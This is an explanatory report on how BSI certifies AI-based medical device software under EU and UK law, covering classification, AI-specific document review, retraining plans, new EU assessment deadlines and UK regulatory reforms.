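# BSI as an assessor of AI-based medical device software in the EU and the UK

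## What BSI does and when AI software needs its approval

BSI, the British Standards Institution, is a standards and certification group that medical device manufacturers pay to check their products before sale. For the European Union, it does this through BSI Group The Netherlands B.V. in Amsterdam. That company is a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products against EU law. For Great Britain, the group uses BSI Assurance UK Ltd in Milton Keynes. The MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator, has designated that company as an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body.

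In the EU, public and private organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices under the supervision of national authorities. No central EU agency licenses the devices. Software that uses machine learning goes through the same system as scanners and hip implants. Whether a program needs approval from BSI or another notified body depends mostly on the purpose its manufacturer claims for it.

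### How a device reaches the EU market

The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the MDR and since amended. A related regulation, the IVDR (2017/746), covers tests on specimens such as blood and tissue. Both require manufacturers to put their devices through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether a device meets the legal requirements for sale.

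The manufacturer first defines the device's intended purpose, which is the use stated on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The purpose and its associated risks determine the device's class, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. The manufacturer also compiles technical documentation, which is the evidence on the device's design, risks, testing and clinical performance. It runs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring its devices.

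*A Roadmap for SMEs and Startups* (Leoni and Pinsi, 2025), a BSI white paper, sets out a timetable for small companies. It has them define the device's purpose and class at the concept stage and address the quality system at the planning stage, because notified bodies often review that system first. It also advises them to start talking to a notified body while they are still designing the device.

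A device's class determines whether its manufacturer needs outside approval. A Class I manufacturer normally signs its own declaration of conformity, and nobody outside the company has to review the file before sale. Sterile devices, measuring devices and reusable surgical instruments are partial exceptions. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can apply the CE mark, the sign of conformity that lets a device move freely within the EU.

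The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documentation, though not always for every product. For Class III, it examines the file of each device. For Class IIb, it must examine at least one representative device per generic device group, although most implants are assessed individually. For Class IIa, it must examine at least one device per category. The sampling plan must cover every device on a certificate before the certificate expires. A company with several Class IIa programs can therefore hold a valid certificate before assessors have examined every file, while a start-up with one product will have had its only file examined as the sample.

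A certificate lasts at most five years. During that time, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, makes unannounced visits, and must approve in advance any significant changes to the design or intended purpose. For devices that contain AI, BSI adds a separate specialist examination called the AI review.

### When software is a medical device

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. General-purpose software is not a medical device, even when a hospital uses it, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

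The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of member state representatives under a Commission chair, explains the boundary in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). Its guidance does not bind the courts. The document sets out a sequence of questions. Is the product software? Is it an accessory to a device, or does it drive one? If neither, does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit or simply search it? Does it act for the benefit of individual patients, rather than aggregate population data? Does it have a medical purpose of its own?

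The technique behind software doesn't affect whether it is a medical device, so a neural network and a hand-written formula are treated the same if their manufacturers make the same claims. The MDCG states explicitly that the risk of harm doesn't affect this decision either. Risk matters only afterwards, when the manufacturer works out the device's class.

### How Rule 11 sorts software

Annex VIII of the MDR contains 22 classification rules, and Rule 11 is the one for software. In the 2019 edition of the guidance, on the European Commission's website, the MDCG divides it into three sub-rules:

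- Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions belongs in Class IIa. It rises to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes belongs in Class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
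- All other software belongs in Class I.

Read literally, the first sub-rule could push a great deal of software into Class III, since few medical decisions could never contribute to a death. The MDCG reads it more narrowly. It asks whether a decision based on wrong information from the software is "reasonably likely" to have such an impact. It also borrows a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators, which crosses the patient's condition with the weight of the software's output:

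| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The grid has no Class I cell, as BSI's webinar for manufacturers, *Medical Device Software and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), points out. Class I still applies to software outside the first two sub-rules, but *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explainer from the compliance software company OpenRegulatory, calls it a small residual category in practice. This was a big change for the industry. OpenRegulatory notes elsewhere that software for diagnostic and therapeutic decisions was typically Class I under the directives that the MDR replaced, so manufacturers could certify it themselves.

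Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer claims it is for. Suppose a company trains a machine-learning model on recorded speech. If it sells the model to offices as a dictation tool, the tool is not a medical device, and selling the same tool to a hospital doesn't change that.

Now the company markets it to people with cerebral palsy as an app that turns unclear speech into a clear synthetic voice. Compensating for a disability is a medical purpose, but nobody makes a diagnostic or therapeutic decision from the output, so the app falls into Class I. The closest official example is in a May 2025 draft of the guidance, where the MDCG puts an app that converts selected symbols into spoken language in Class I.

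Next the company uses the model to analyze audio of patients who lost their speech after a stroke and rank exercises for a speech therapist to choose from. Although the therapist still decides, the output now informs a decision about therapy, so the product moves to Class IIa and the company needs a notified body for the first time. The draft classifies software that ranks chemotherapy options for a clinician the same way.

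If the company claims that the model can diagnose depression from a patient's voice, the model is in Class IIb, because it diagnoses a serious condition. The MDCG puts software that scores depression from a patient's reported symptoms in the same class. If the company offers the model to emergency departments to diagnose acute stroke, so that doctors can decide on treatment immediately, the model is in Class III. The MDCG's example for that class is software that analyses images to inform the same decision.

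If the company removed the therapist from the Class IIa version and let the model assess the patient and adjust the therapy by itself, a different rule, Rule 22 on closed-loop systems, could put the product in Class III. The draft draws this contrast for cognitive therapy software. However, OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24*, on the wider classification guidance, warns that human review does not automatically reduce the class, and that its effectiveness has to be credible in the intended use.

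The speech model could be identical in every version, so a manufacturer has an incentive to state a modest purpose and make stronger claims in its advertising. The legal definition of intended purpose partly prevents this because it includes promotional material, and BSI told manufacturers in 2023 that a stated purpose is incomplete if it leaves out uses they claim on their websites. If the manufacturer and the notified body disagree about the class, the national authority decides. However, Class I products usually have no notified body involved, so an understated purpose may go unchallenged until an authority notices the product.

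Rule 11 may change. The MDCG revision that the European Commission announced in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) left its structure unchanged, but in December 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the rule. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the proposal aims to match class more closely to clinical risk and to avoid putting software with little impact on patients in too high a class. The medical technology industry also wants a change, but a somewhat different one. In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, the trade association COCIR objects that terms such as "inform" and "drive" remain too open to interpretation. The proposal was still before the legislature in June 2026, when *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from the Council of the European Union, gave early 2027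 as the European Parliament's target for a vote.

### BSI's two assessment companies

Every notified body has a four-digit number. BSI's Dutch company has the number 2797, and its British company, now an approved body, has 0086. BSI says the Dutch company is designated for the full scope of the MDR and the IVDR, and the British one is the only UK approved body that reviews all three types of device in British law: general devices, active implants and in vitro diagnostics. The government's *List of UK approved bodies for medical devices*, as updated in December 2025, gives 31 December 2030 as the expiry date of the British company's designations for general devices and active implants.

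The split resulted from Brexit. Under the MDR, a notified body must be established in a member state or in a country that has a suitable agreement with the EU. BSI had done its European work from the UK, and a no-deal exit threatened the certificates it had already issued. A guide from the time, *Medical device manufacturers emergency preparation for Brexit*, stated that companies could not lawfully sell products with UK-issued certificates in the remaining 27 member states from 30 March 2019. BSI set up in the Netherlands and offered clients a shortened procedure for moving their certificates there, but a backlog soon slowed it.

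The Dutch company was designated under the three older device directives in November 2018. This made BSI the first UK notified body to gain a designation in another EU country after the UK's decision to leave the EU, according to MedTech Europe's *BSI announcement (Netherlands)* (2018). On 6 November 2019, the Dutch Ministry of Health informed BSI that the Dutch company had also been designated under the MDR, according to Brennan's *BSI's Dutch Notified Body is Latest to be Designated Under MDR* (2019). It was the seventh body designated under the regulation, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *BSI Netherlands Designated Against EU MDR In Vital Move*. The British company already held an MDR designation, so for a short time BSI could assess devices for the EU from both countries.

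Device assessment is only one of the BSI group's businesses. BSI is also the UK's national standards body and publishes British Standards. It certifies companies against management standards, including ISO 13485 for device manufacturers' quality systems, sells training worldwide, and offers professional services that include cybersecurity testing. Neither an ISO 13485 certificate from BSI nor BSI training gives a manufacturer the right to put a CE mark on a product. For that, the manufacturer needs a certificate from BSI as a notified body under the MDR or IVDR.

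### Who pays, and who watches BSI

The manufacturer can choose any notified body with the right designation, and it contracts with and pays that body directly. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, and BSI's list for MDR and IVDR work took effect on 1 January 2025.

BSI therefore has a commercial interest in keeping the companies it assesses as clients. A manufacturer that finds BSI too demanding can take its next product to another notified body. The *Member list* (2026) of Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, has more than 40 entries, although some are sister companies.

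Among other prohibitions, Annex VII of the EU's MDR bars a notified body from designing, making or marketing the kinds of device it assesses. The notified body may not provide consultancy to the manufacturer on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of devices under assessment, or have links to an organisation that does. These rules also bind any larger organisation that the notified body belongs to, so another part of the BSI group cannot give the advice instead. A notified body may still offer general training that is not specific to a client, and may exchange technical information and regulatory guidance with an applicant. In some meetings, it is probably hard to explain a requirement without advising on how to meet it.

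Staff who used to work for a client, or advised it on devices, may not assess that client for three years afterward. The pay of assessors and top managers may not depend on the results of assessments. The body must rotate the members of its teams, and whoever makes the final decision on a certificate must not have carried out the assessment.

The regulation also makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. Notified bodies may not advertise themselves as quicker, easier or less strict than their competitors. BSI comes fairly close to breaking this last rule. Leoni and Pinsi devote a section of their white paper to reasons for choosing BSI, and point out that it was then the only notified body to publish its lead times, "a key factor for time-sensitive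 product launches". This claim is probably permissible because it is about openness rather than speed, but it shows BSI competing for clients on something other than rigour.

The Dutch authority responsible for notified bodies supervises BSI's Dutch company. It can suspend, restrict or withdraw the company's designation, and order the company to withdraw certificates it should not have issued. The European Commission investigates concerns about a body's competence together with the MDCG, and can act itself if the member state fails to. The national authorities undergo peer review every three years. In Great Britain, the MHRA supervises BSI's approved body.

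These safeguards work well against the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as paying assessors a bonus for each certificate or letting them assess their own designs. They do much less about the conflict that arises because the company's income comes from the manufacturers it assesses. Outsiders also have difficulty judging the result, because the assessment report goes to the manufacturer and the notified body's staff are bound by professional secrecy.

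The reform now before the EU legislature would tighten supervision of notified bodies, partly by having joint teams of national and Commission-nominated experts help monitor them. It would also cut the fees that very small and small manufacturers pay. According to the Council of the European Union, several governments fear that the cuts could endanger the notified bodies' finances.

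## How BSI assesses AI software under the EU device rules

The MDR has no rules specific to AI, so BSI bases its AI review on a general rule for software. Section 17.2 of Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software "in accordance with the state of the art", taking into account the development life cycle, risk management, information security, verification and validation. The state of the art is, roughly, what competent developers currently know how to do. As it advances, a notified body can expect more of manufacturers without any change in the law. Doerge and Pérez Ruiz (2025) gave this reason for the review in *Interplay of Medical Devices and AI*, a BSI webinar for manufacturers. They said AI experts would assess the AI parts of a device separately because AI had advanced and its risks had become more evident.

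### From application to certificate

One of the webinar's case studies is software that uses deep learning to analyse CT scans. It marks areas that may show intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and removes bone from the image to make blood vessels easier to see. BSI puts the product in Class IIa, which is debatable because the MDCG gives stroke-imaging software as an example of Class III. The product is still a good example for following an application.

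The manufacturer describes its company and product, and BSI responds with a proposal. After they sign a contract, BSI audits the quality management system in two stages and reviews the technical documentation, according to its outline of the process. In a webinar, BSI (2026) told manufacturers that it tests products only "if appropriate". For AI software, the reviewers probably work mostly from the manufacturer's own test results.

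A scheme manager is the manufacturer's main contact during the review and after certification, and a project manager schedules the work. The primary reviewer, a technical specialist, assesses the technical documentation, and a clinical specialist assesses the clinical evidence. An AI specialist also joins the review because the product contains AI. The initial AI review usually takes two days, according to Doerge and Pérez Ruiz.

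The reviewers send questions, and the manufacturer answers them or corrects the file. BSI then decides on the certificate and enters the result in Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices. For Class IIa devices, BSI presumably samples the AI documentation in the same way as the rest, so if a manufacturer sells several similar programs, the AI specialist may not see a particular one until after BSI has issued the certificate.

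BSI's designation is weak evidence of how good its AI specialists are. In a position paper on changes to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, BSI (2026) acknowledged that the authorities had assessed whether MDR notified bodies had staff competent in medical devices, "not AI-specific risks or systems".

### What the AI specialist looks for

BSI's public checklist for the AI review fits on one slide. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (Team-NB and IG-NB, 2024), a questionnaire of about 190 questions, shows what notified bodies expect more generally. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, and IG-NB, its German counterpart, wrote it together after the MDCG asked notified bodies for common guidance. Team-NB (2026) still listed it as active on 30 June 2026. Other reviewers and the quality auditors cover many of the questions. An AI specialist who covered all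 of them in two working days would have about five minutes for each.

The questionnaire isn't mandatory, and its requirements apply to the manufacturer's processes rather than the product. For example, it doesn't specify what share of haemorrhages a program must find.

**Data.** BSI wants a clear description of the training and test data, and of the tools and environments the manufacturer used for training, testing and deployment. Team-NB and IG-NB ask why the number of records is sufficient, how the manufacturer chose them and whether they represent the intended patients. They also ask who labelled the data and how the manufacturer checked the labellers' competence and reviewed the labels. For the CT software, the labels would be radiologists' judgements of where there is bleeding, and the model can learn any mistakes in them. The manufacturer must also show that it kept the test data out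 of training, because testing a model on scans used to train it overstates its performance.

**Bias and robustness.** An average can hide poor results in a small group of patients, so the associations ask for performance figures by subgroup as well as overall. They also ask the manufacturer to examine the cases in which the model performed particularly badly. For robustness, the manufacturer has to specify how the software behaves when conditions get worse, for example when a scan is in the wrong format or comes from a patient outside the intended population.

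**Drift.** A model can become less accurate after release even if nobody changes it. If a hospital buys new scanners, its images may no longer resemble the training data (data drift). The relationship between the images and the correct answer can also change (concept drift). The surveillance plan should explain how the manufacturer will detect both. Team-NB and IG-NB add a less familiar risk, "performative prediction", in which a model's output changes the outcome it predicts. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early, the treatment may prevent the predicted event, and the warning will then look like an error in later data.

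**Cybersecurity.** BSI names the threat of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The associations add evasion attacks, which use manipulated inputs to cause a wrong result, and extraction of the model or its training data. They warn that such attacks exploit weaknesses inherent in the algorithms, which an ordinary software patch may not fix.

On human oversight, BSI's checklist covers transparency, autonomy, misuse and usability. The questionnaire has a more practical test, which is whether the manufacturer examined if users check the results or trust them blindly. This matters a great deal for the CT software, because its claim to be an aid depends on a radiologist still looking at the whole scan.

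**Validation and clinical evidence.** BSI expects protocols and reports for verification and validation. Team-NB and IG-NB want evidence that the expected clinical benefit occurs and outweighs any risks AI adds compared with conventional methods, so high accuracy on stored scans isn't enough. They also ask why the manufacturer did not use a simpler and more interpretable model.

The associations cite a law or a standard for most questions, but not for several on labelling and on choosing a model, including the one about simpler models. Those expectations are based on the notified bodies' own view of good practice, and a manufacturer that disagrees has no text to cite.

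Doerge and Pérez Ruiz also listed the problems that BSI meets in AI certification, without saying how common each one is:

- Models are opaque, especially deep-learning models.
- Data sources are incomplete, and manufacturers have not checked their training and validation data well enough for quality and bias.
- Risk management files lack AI-specific material, such as a robust plan for failures during deployment.
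- The clinical evidence does not support the claims or show that the model works beyond the data used to develop it.
- Manufacturers have not fully validated bias and fairness.
- Processes for managing the algorithm over its life are weak or missing.

Only the first of these is a property of the technology. The others are mostly gaps in the manufacturer's work or evidence. A document review is well suited to finding those gaps, but it is less likely to detect unrepresentative data when the file is well written.

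### Self-learning systems and planned changes

Most of this evidence describes a model at one point in time. If a system keeps learning in use, the evidence may no longer describe it accurately, and a large enough change in performance may require a new conformity assessment before release. Team-NB and IG-NB therefore state that notified bodies do not currently consider self-learning devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them operating safely within validated limits. BSI offers reviews of both locked models and "living and learning AI", which is consistent with that exception.

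More commonly, manufacturers plan to release a locked model and retrain it from time to time. In BSI's case study, the manufacturer of the CT software submits a change management plan that covers both retraining and changes to the neural network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). The manufacturer proposes to release a new version whenever it performs at least as well as the original.

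BSI rejects the architecture changes because it classes a new architecture as a substantial change. Under the MDR, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and the notified body decides whether they need further assessment. BSI defines "substantial" using NBOG 2014-3, guidance from the time of the older directives that counts changes affecting a device's compliance or approved design as substantial. The tests in the file were done on a different network, so they don't show that the new one is safe, and the manufacturer would have to apply for a new certificate. Requiring a new certificate seems stricter than the MDR's wording, which lets a notified body approve a substantial change through a supplement to the existing one.

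The line between architecture and retraining is also less clear technically than on paper. Retraining changes a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Bharath pointed out in *Recent advancements in AI*, a BSI white paper from May 2019, that changing only the weights can entirely change what the system does.

In its second answer, BSI allows for planned retraining but considers equal performance too weak a condition for release. Suppose the test set contains 100 scans with bleeding, 80 from one make of scanner and 20 from another. The original model finds 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, while the retrained model finds 78 and 12. Both find 90 out of 100, but the retrained model misses 40% of the haemorrhages on the second make of scanner, compared with 10% for the original. The retrained model could also have become easier to attack without becoming less accurate. BSI therefore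 wants the manufacturer to repeat all the benchmarks behind the original approval, including those for robustness, cybersecurity and unwanted bias, and to go back through every step of the AI life cycle.

### From white paper to international specification

BSI's guidance on machine learning comes largely from its work on standards. In February 2019, it published a first position paper with AAMI, the US standards organisation for medical devices, with support from the MHRA (Controls Drives Automation, *BSI issues position paper on emergence of AI and machine learning algorithms*, 2019).

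Bharath, an academic at Imperial College London, wrote his white paper three months later. It carries a disclaimer that it is not BSI's official position, but several of its ideas about certification are close to what notified bodies now ask for. He suggested giving each set of weights a unique digital signature so that nobody could confuse two versions of a model. He also suggested keeping the training data as part of the system's specification. The 2024 questionnaire also asks for version control of models and datasets. For devices that adapt to a patient, Bharath imagined agreed bounds on their behaviour, similar to the later exception for self-learning systems.

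Another of Bharath's proposals has made less progress. He expected certification to rely on open, agreed sets of test cases that every candidate system would have to pass. The questionnaire has no such requirement, so each manufacturer can use its own test set, and the reviewer has to judge whether the test was hard enough.

BSI and AAMI published a second position paper, on adapting regulation and standards to machine learning (AAMI, 2020). In 2022, AAMI followed it with a consensus report developed with BSI, which the US Food and Drug Administration recognised (AAMI, 2023). The resulting British Standard, BS/AAMI 34971, is BSI's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). It explains how to apply ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to machine learning. Drafting panels from the two organisations agreed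 on a common text, according to BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971*. The standard has influenced notified bodies beyond BSI. The joint questionnaire cites it for most of the questions on collecting data.

In June 2026, ISO published its own guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), a new text that builds on the earlier work. In the final draft, ISO credits AAMI's version of the guide with "valuable input" and advises manufacturers to set a model's acceptance criteria before testing, so that the results do not influence the criteria.

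*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, praises the specification's expanded table of hazards and its treatment of retraining and autonomy. It mainly criticises the specification for rarely explaining how much is enough. The specification mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift but gives no method for setting them. BSI's reviewers still have to judge these case by case.

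The specification, the most detailed international guidance on machine-learning risks in devices, also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI from its scope. NSF considers this boundary hard to apply, because such models are a form of machine learning and some products combine them with other techniques. The exclusion already affects BSI's work, since BSI's 2026 blog post about its AI reviews names a product from Tonic Easy Medical that uses a large language model.

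### How many reviews BSI has done

BSI (2025) announced that it had completed its 50th AI review under the MDR and IVDR in June 2025. It completed the 50 reviews within two years, for manufacturers operating in 15 countries. BSI's undated service page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Devices (MD)*, puts the total at over 100, and the 2026 blog post puts it at more than 125. BSI therefore completed at least 75 reviews in the year and a half after the first 50, which is at least about twice the earlier pace.

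These are counts of reviews, and BSI doesn't say how many led to a certificate. It gives no figures for refusals, withdrawn applications, certificates with conditions, or devices that later failed or had to be corrected. It's also unclear whether BSI counts a second review of a modified device separately. The satisfied manufacturers quoted in the blog post are not a random sample.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), commissioned by the European Commission, surveyed all 52 bodies designated under the MDR. By 28 February 2026, they had received 31,902 applications and refused 989, or about 3%. The total includes applications still under assessment and requests to change existing certificates, so the refusal rate for completed first assessments could be quite different. The published results do not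 separate AI devices from others.

### New rules on quotations, deadlines and published figures

Some information about notified bodies' performance will soon become public. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) responds to wide differences in how notified bodies quote prices, set timelines and renew certificates. It came into force on 25 May 2026, but most of its rules apply later.

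From 25 February 2027, a notified body must give manufacturers a quotation that lists the costs of assessing the quality system and the technical documentation separately. The quotation must also include typical surveillance costs, possible extras and a timeline. If the estimate rises by more than 10%, the notified body must tell the manufacturer in advance and explain why. The manufacturer has to describe any specific technologies in the device, so BSI should know about an AI component before it quotes a price.

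The same date brings maximum times for each stage. The notified body may stop the clock a limited number of times while the manufacturer answers questions or corrects problems:

| Stage | Maximum days | Interruptions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Application review and contract | 30 | 1 |
| Quality system audit | 120 | 4, plus 2 per additional site audited |
| Product verification, including the documentation review | 90 | 4 |
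| Decision and certificate | 20 | 1 |
| Initial review of a planned change | 30 | 5 in total with the next stage |
| Further assessment of the change | 90 | 5 in total with the previous stage |
| Supplement to the certificate | 20 | 1 |

For the CT software, the audit and the documentation review would normally run in parallel, so certification would take at most 170 days from a complete application, excluding interruptions. A change that needs full assessment could take 140 days. The manufacturer and the notified body agree on how long each interruption lasts, so the actual time may be much longer. A notified body is not allowed to refuse a certificate only because the time limit has passed.

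These limits apply only to procedures for which the two sides sign an agreement on or after 25 February 2027. BSI's notice to clients, *Publication of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977 Revision of Annex VII* (2026), reports that BSI has begun to build the requirements into its own procedures. Notified bodies have raised concerns that they may lack the resources to meet the deadlines, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

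New renewal rules apply to certificates expiring from 25 November 2027. The notified body will focus on changes to the device, experience from the market and developments in the state of the art, without repeating the original assessment. For an AI device, the manufacturer's monitoring for drift therefore matters more, because the AI specialist will not normally review the whole original file again.

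Notified bodies must also publish a yearly report on how long their assessments take and the median total cost. BSI's *Annex VII* (2026), a timeline of the changes, says the first is due on 30 April 2028. That report will cover work completed in 2027, but the monitoring rules apply only to agreements signed after 25 May 2027. Slow assessments will not be finished by the end of December, so the first figures will probably make notified bodies look faster than they are. The regulation does not require separate figures for AI devices or a count of refusals.

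## BSI as a UK approved body

The EU's new deadlines and reporting duties do not bind BSI's British company, because it works under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (UK MDR), which still follow the EU directives that the MDR and IVDR replaced. The UK MDR route is for Great Britain only. Devices sold in Northern Ireland must meet the EU rules and carry a CE mark, as the law firm Covington's *UK MHRA announces consultation on the indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026) explains.

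### The British route to market

As in the EU, the manufacturer starts by defining the product's intended purpose, working out its class and compiling the technical documentation. British law has no separate category for AI, which the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes as a subset of software as a medical device.

Much as in the EU, manufacturers self-declare Class I devices and need outside certification from Class IIa upwards. In the UK, the certificate comes from an approved body, and the product carries the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark. If BSI issues the certificate, BSI's number, 0086, appears beside the mark.

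The manufacturer must also register the device with the MHRA. A company based abroad needs a UK responsible person, who deals with the regulator on its behalf. Registration gives the MHRA a record of the product and who is answerable for it, but does not involve assessing the evidence.

BSI has published much less about how it examines AI on this route. It describes its AI review as part of MDR and IVDR assessments, so it is uncertain whether a product that goes only through the British company gets the same specialist examination. The UK MDR provides a legal basis for one because, like the MDR, it requires manufacturers to validate software according to the state of the art. However, that requirement does not mention information security, so a manufacturer might find it easier to object to some of BSI's questions about attacks on a model.

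### One product, two classes

The UK MDR has no equivalent of the EU MDR's Rule 11. It treats stand-alone software as an "active device", meaning one that depends on a source of power, and classifies it under rules drafted mainly for equipment such as patient monitors and infusion pumps. Under Rule 10, an active device for diagnosis is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes". It is in Class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger. Under Rule 12, active devices that no other rule covers are in Class I. Software that drives another device is in the same class as that device.

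The speech model that ranks exercises for a therapist is in Class IIa in the EU and needs a notified body. In Great Britain, its class depends on whether it diagnoses or monitors a vital physiological process. Ranking speech exercises does neither, so the model falls into Class I under Rule 12. The company can declare conformity itself, apply the UKCA mark, register with the MHRA and start selling to British hospitals while the EU assessment in Amsterdam is still pending.

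The version that diagnoses depression from a patient's voice is in Class IIb in the EU. Its class in Great Britain is harder to determine, because "direct diagnosis" in Rule 10 could be read as covering any disease or only vital processes such as breathing and heart function.

British law may move closer to the EU's on this point. According to Zenopa's *MHRA Consults on New UK Medical Device Regulations* (2026), the MHRA consulted until 19 June 2026 on draft rules for devices entering the British market and will hold a separate consultation on AI devices in 2027.

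### When a certificate from Amsterdam is enough

A manufacturer with a CE mark can avoid the British route. According to the MHRA's *Medical devices regulations*, Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices until June 2030 at the latest. On 21 October 2026, the government confirmed that it intends to remove this time limit for devices that comply with the MDR or IVDR.

EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* reports that, as conditions of recognition, manufacturers must still register their devices with the MHRA, follow British rules on monitoring after sale and, if based abroad, have a UK responsible person. Devices certified under the older EU medical devices directive get only an extension until the end of the EU's transition period, currently 31 December 2028.

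The plan still needs legislation and Parliament's approval, which the MHRA hopes to have before 30 June 2028. Some in the industry have spoken as if the change were already in force. A day after the announcement, InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices* quoted the organisation's head of regulatory affairs as saying that the June 2028 deadline for devices under the older directives no longer applied, but the MHRA's guidance still listed the existing deadlines.

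For most of BSI's clients, a certificate from the Dutch company is enough. The maker of the CT software for detecting haemorrhages can apply once, in Amsterdam, and sell in the EU, Northern Ireland and Great Britain. A certificate from Milton Keynes would cover only Great Britain, so a company that already has the Dutch one would pay another fee without gaining a new market.

Without the change, every manufacturer of such a device would have needed a British certificate from 2030 at the latest to keep selling in Great Britain. The government's decision removes a large source of future work for UK approved bodies. BSI is better protected than a body that works only in Britain, because the group also earns fees for EU certificates through its Amsterdam company. But its British company now competes, in effect, with every notified body in the EU.

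More competition may come from routes that the MHRA said in 2025 it would introduce for devices approved by trusted regulators in countries including Australia. According to Trust's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach*, a briefing from the law firm Burges Salmon, the government dropped its earlier plan to exclude software from these routes.

A manufacturer might still choose the UK approved body if it built the product for the NHS and has no plans to sell elsewhere. Its software may also be in a lower class in Britain than in the EU, and so face a lighter assessment. Or it may want to launch in Britain first, which fits the aim the MHRA stated in 2025 of focusing the UKCA route on innovative technologies that are new to the market, including AI.

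This group is probably small. More than 90% of the devices registered for Great Britain carry a CE mark, and the rest include Class I products that no approved body assesses. Device counts don't measure fees, though, and a few complex AI products could bring in more work than many simple devices.

### What the National Commission recommended

The route for those products is also likely to change. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye specialist and professor of regulatory science. Its report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September and makes 44 recommendations. The Commission wants regulation to rely less on a single assessment before sale and to continue throughout a product's life.

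**Classification.** HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I, which limits regulators' understanding of the risks and benefits. The Commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration. It recommends a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that accounts for clinical risk and the product's life cycle. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) adds that the MHRA should consider regulating software by its functions. That could help with products that combine functions of different risk, such as a harmless appointment tool and a diagnostic one.

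The Commission argues that AI models need regular updates to stay safe and effective, and that the current framework makes this difficult. It wants the MHRA to create a way to authorise changes in advance. BSI dealt with the same problem when the maker of the CT software submitted its retraining plan.

**Monitoring after sale.** Manufacturers would report on their devices' performance more regularly and have a defined process for reporting any decline. The MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems, and introduce a way to identify which version of an AI device a hospital is using. The Commission also wants fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

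Another proposal, staged authorisation, would let AI-ready hospitals use a promising product under extra controls while the manufacturer gathers the evidence for full authorisation.

HTN's summary mentions no recommendation addressed to approved bodies, although several would affect them. For example, if the MHRA moved the exercise-ranking software out of Class I, BSI, which does not currently assess it, could gain its manufacturer as a client. Authorising changes in advance would require BSI to judge whether a manufacturer's planned tests could catch a bad future version of a model, which is harder than comparing two finished versions.

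The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but acceptance did not make any of them law. The UK MDR is already law, including self-declaration for Class I and the stronger duties on monitoring after sale that took effect in June 2025. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first deadlines. The last column of the table is an estimate of what each change would mean for a body such as BSI.

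| Subject | Status | Likely effect on an approved body |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to AI models | Draft guidance promised by December 2026 | Reviews plans for changes, and fewer individual updates |
| Classification | Consultation to begin in 2027 | More software needs a certificate |
| Staged authorisation | Government exploring options | May have to assess incomplete evidence, if it has a role at all |
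| Monitoring after sale | MHRA testing methods with developers | More performance data to check at audits |
| All 44 recommendations | Timetable due by spring 2027 | Depends on the final rules |

Guidance can come quickly because it only explains existing law. Moving software into a higher class would require new regulations, so BSI's British company may work with the current classes for some years.

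### The AI Airlock

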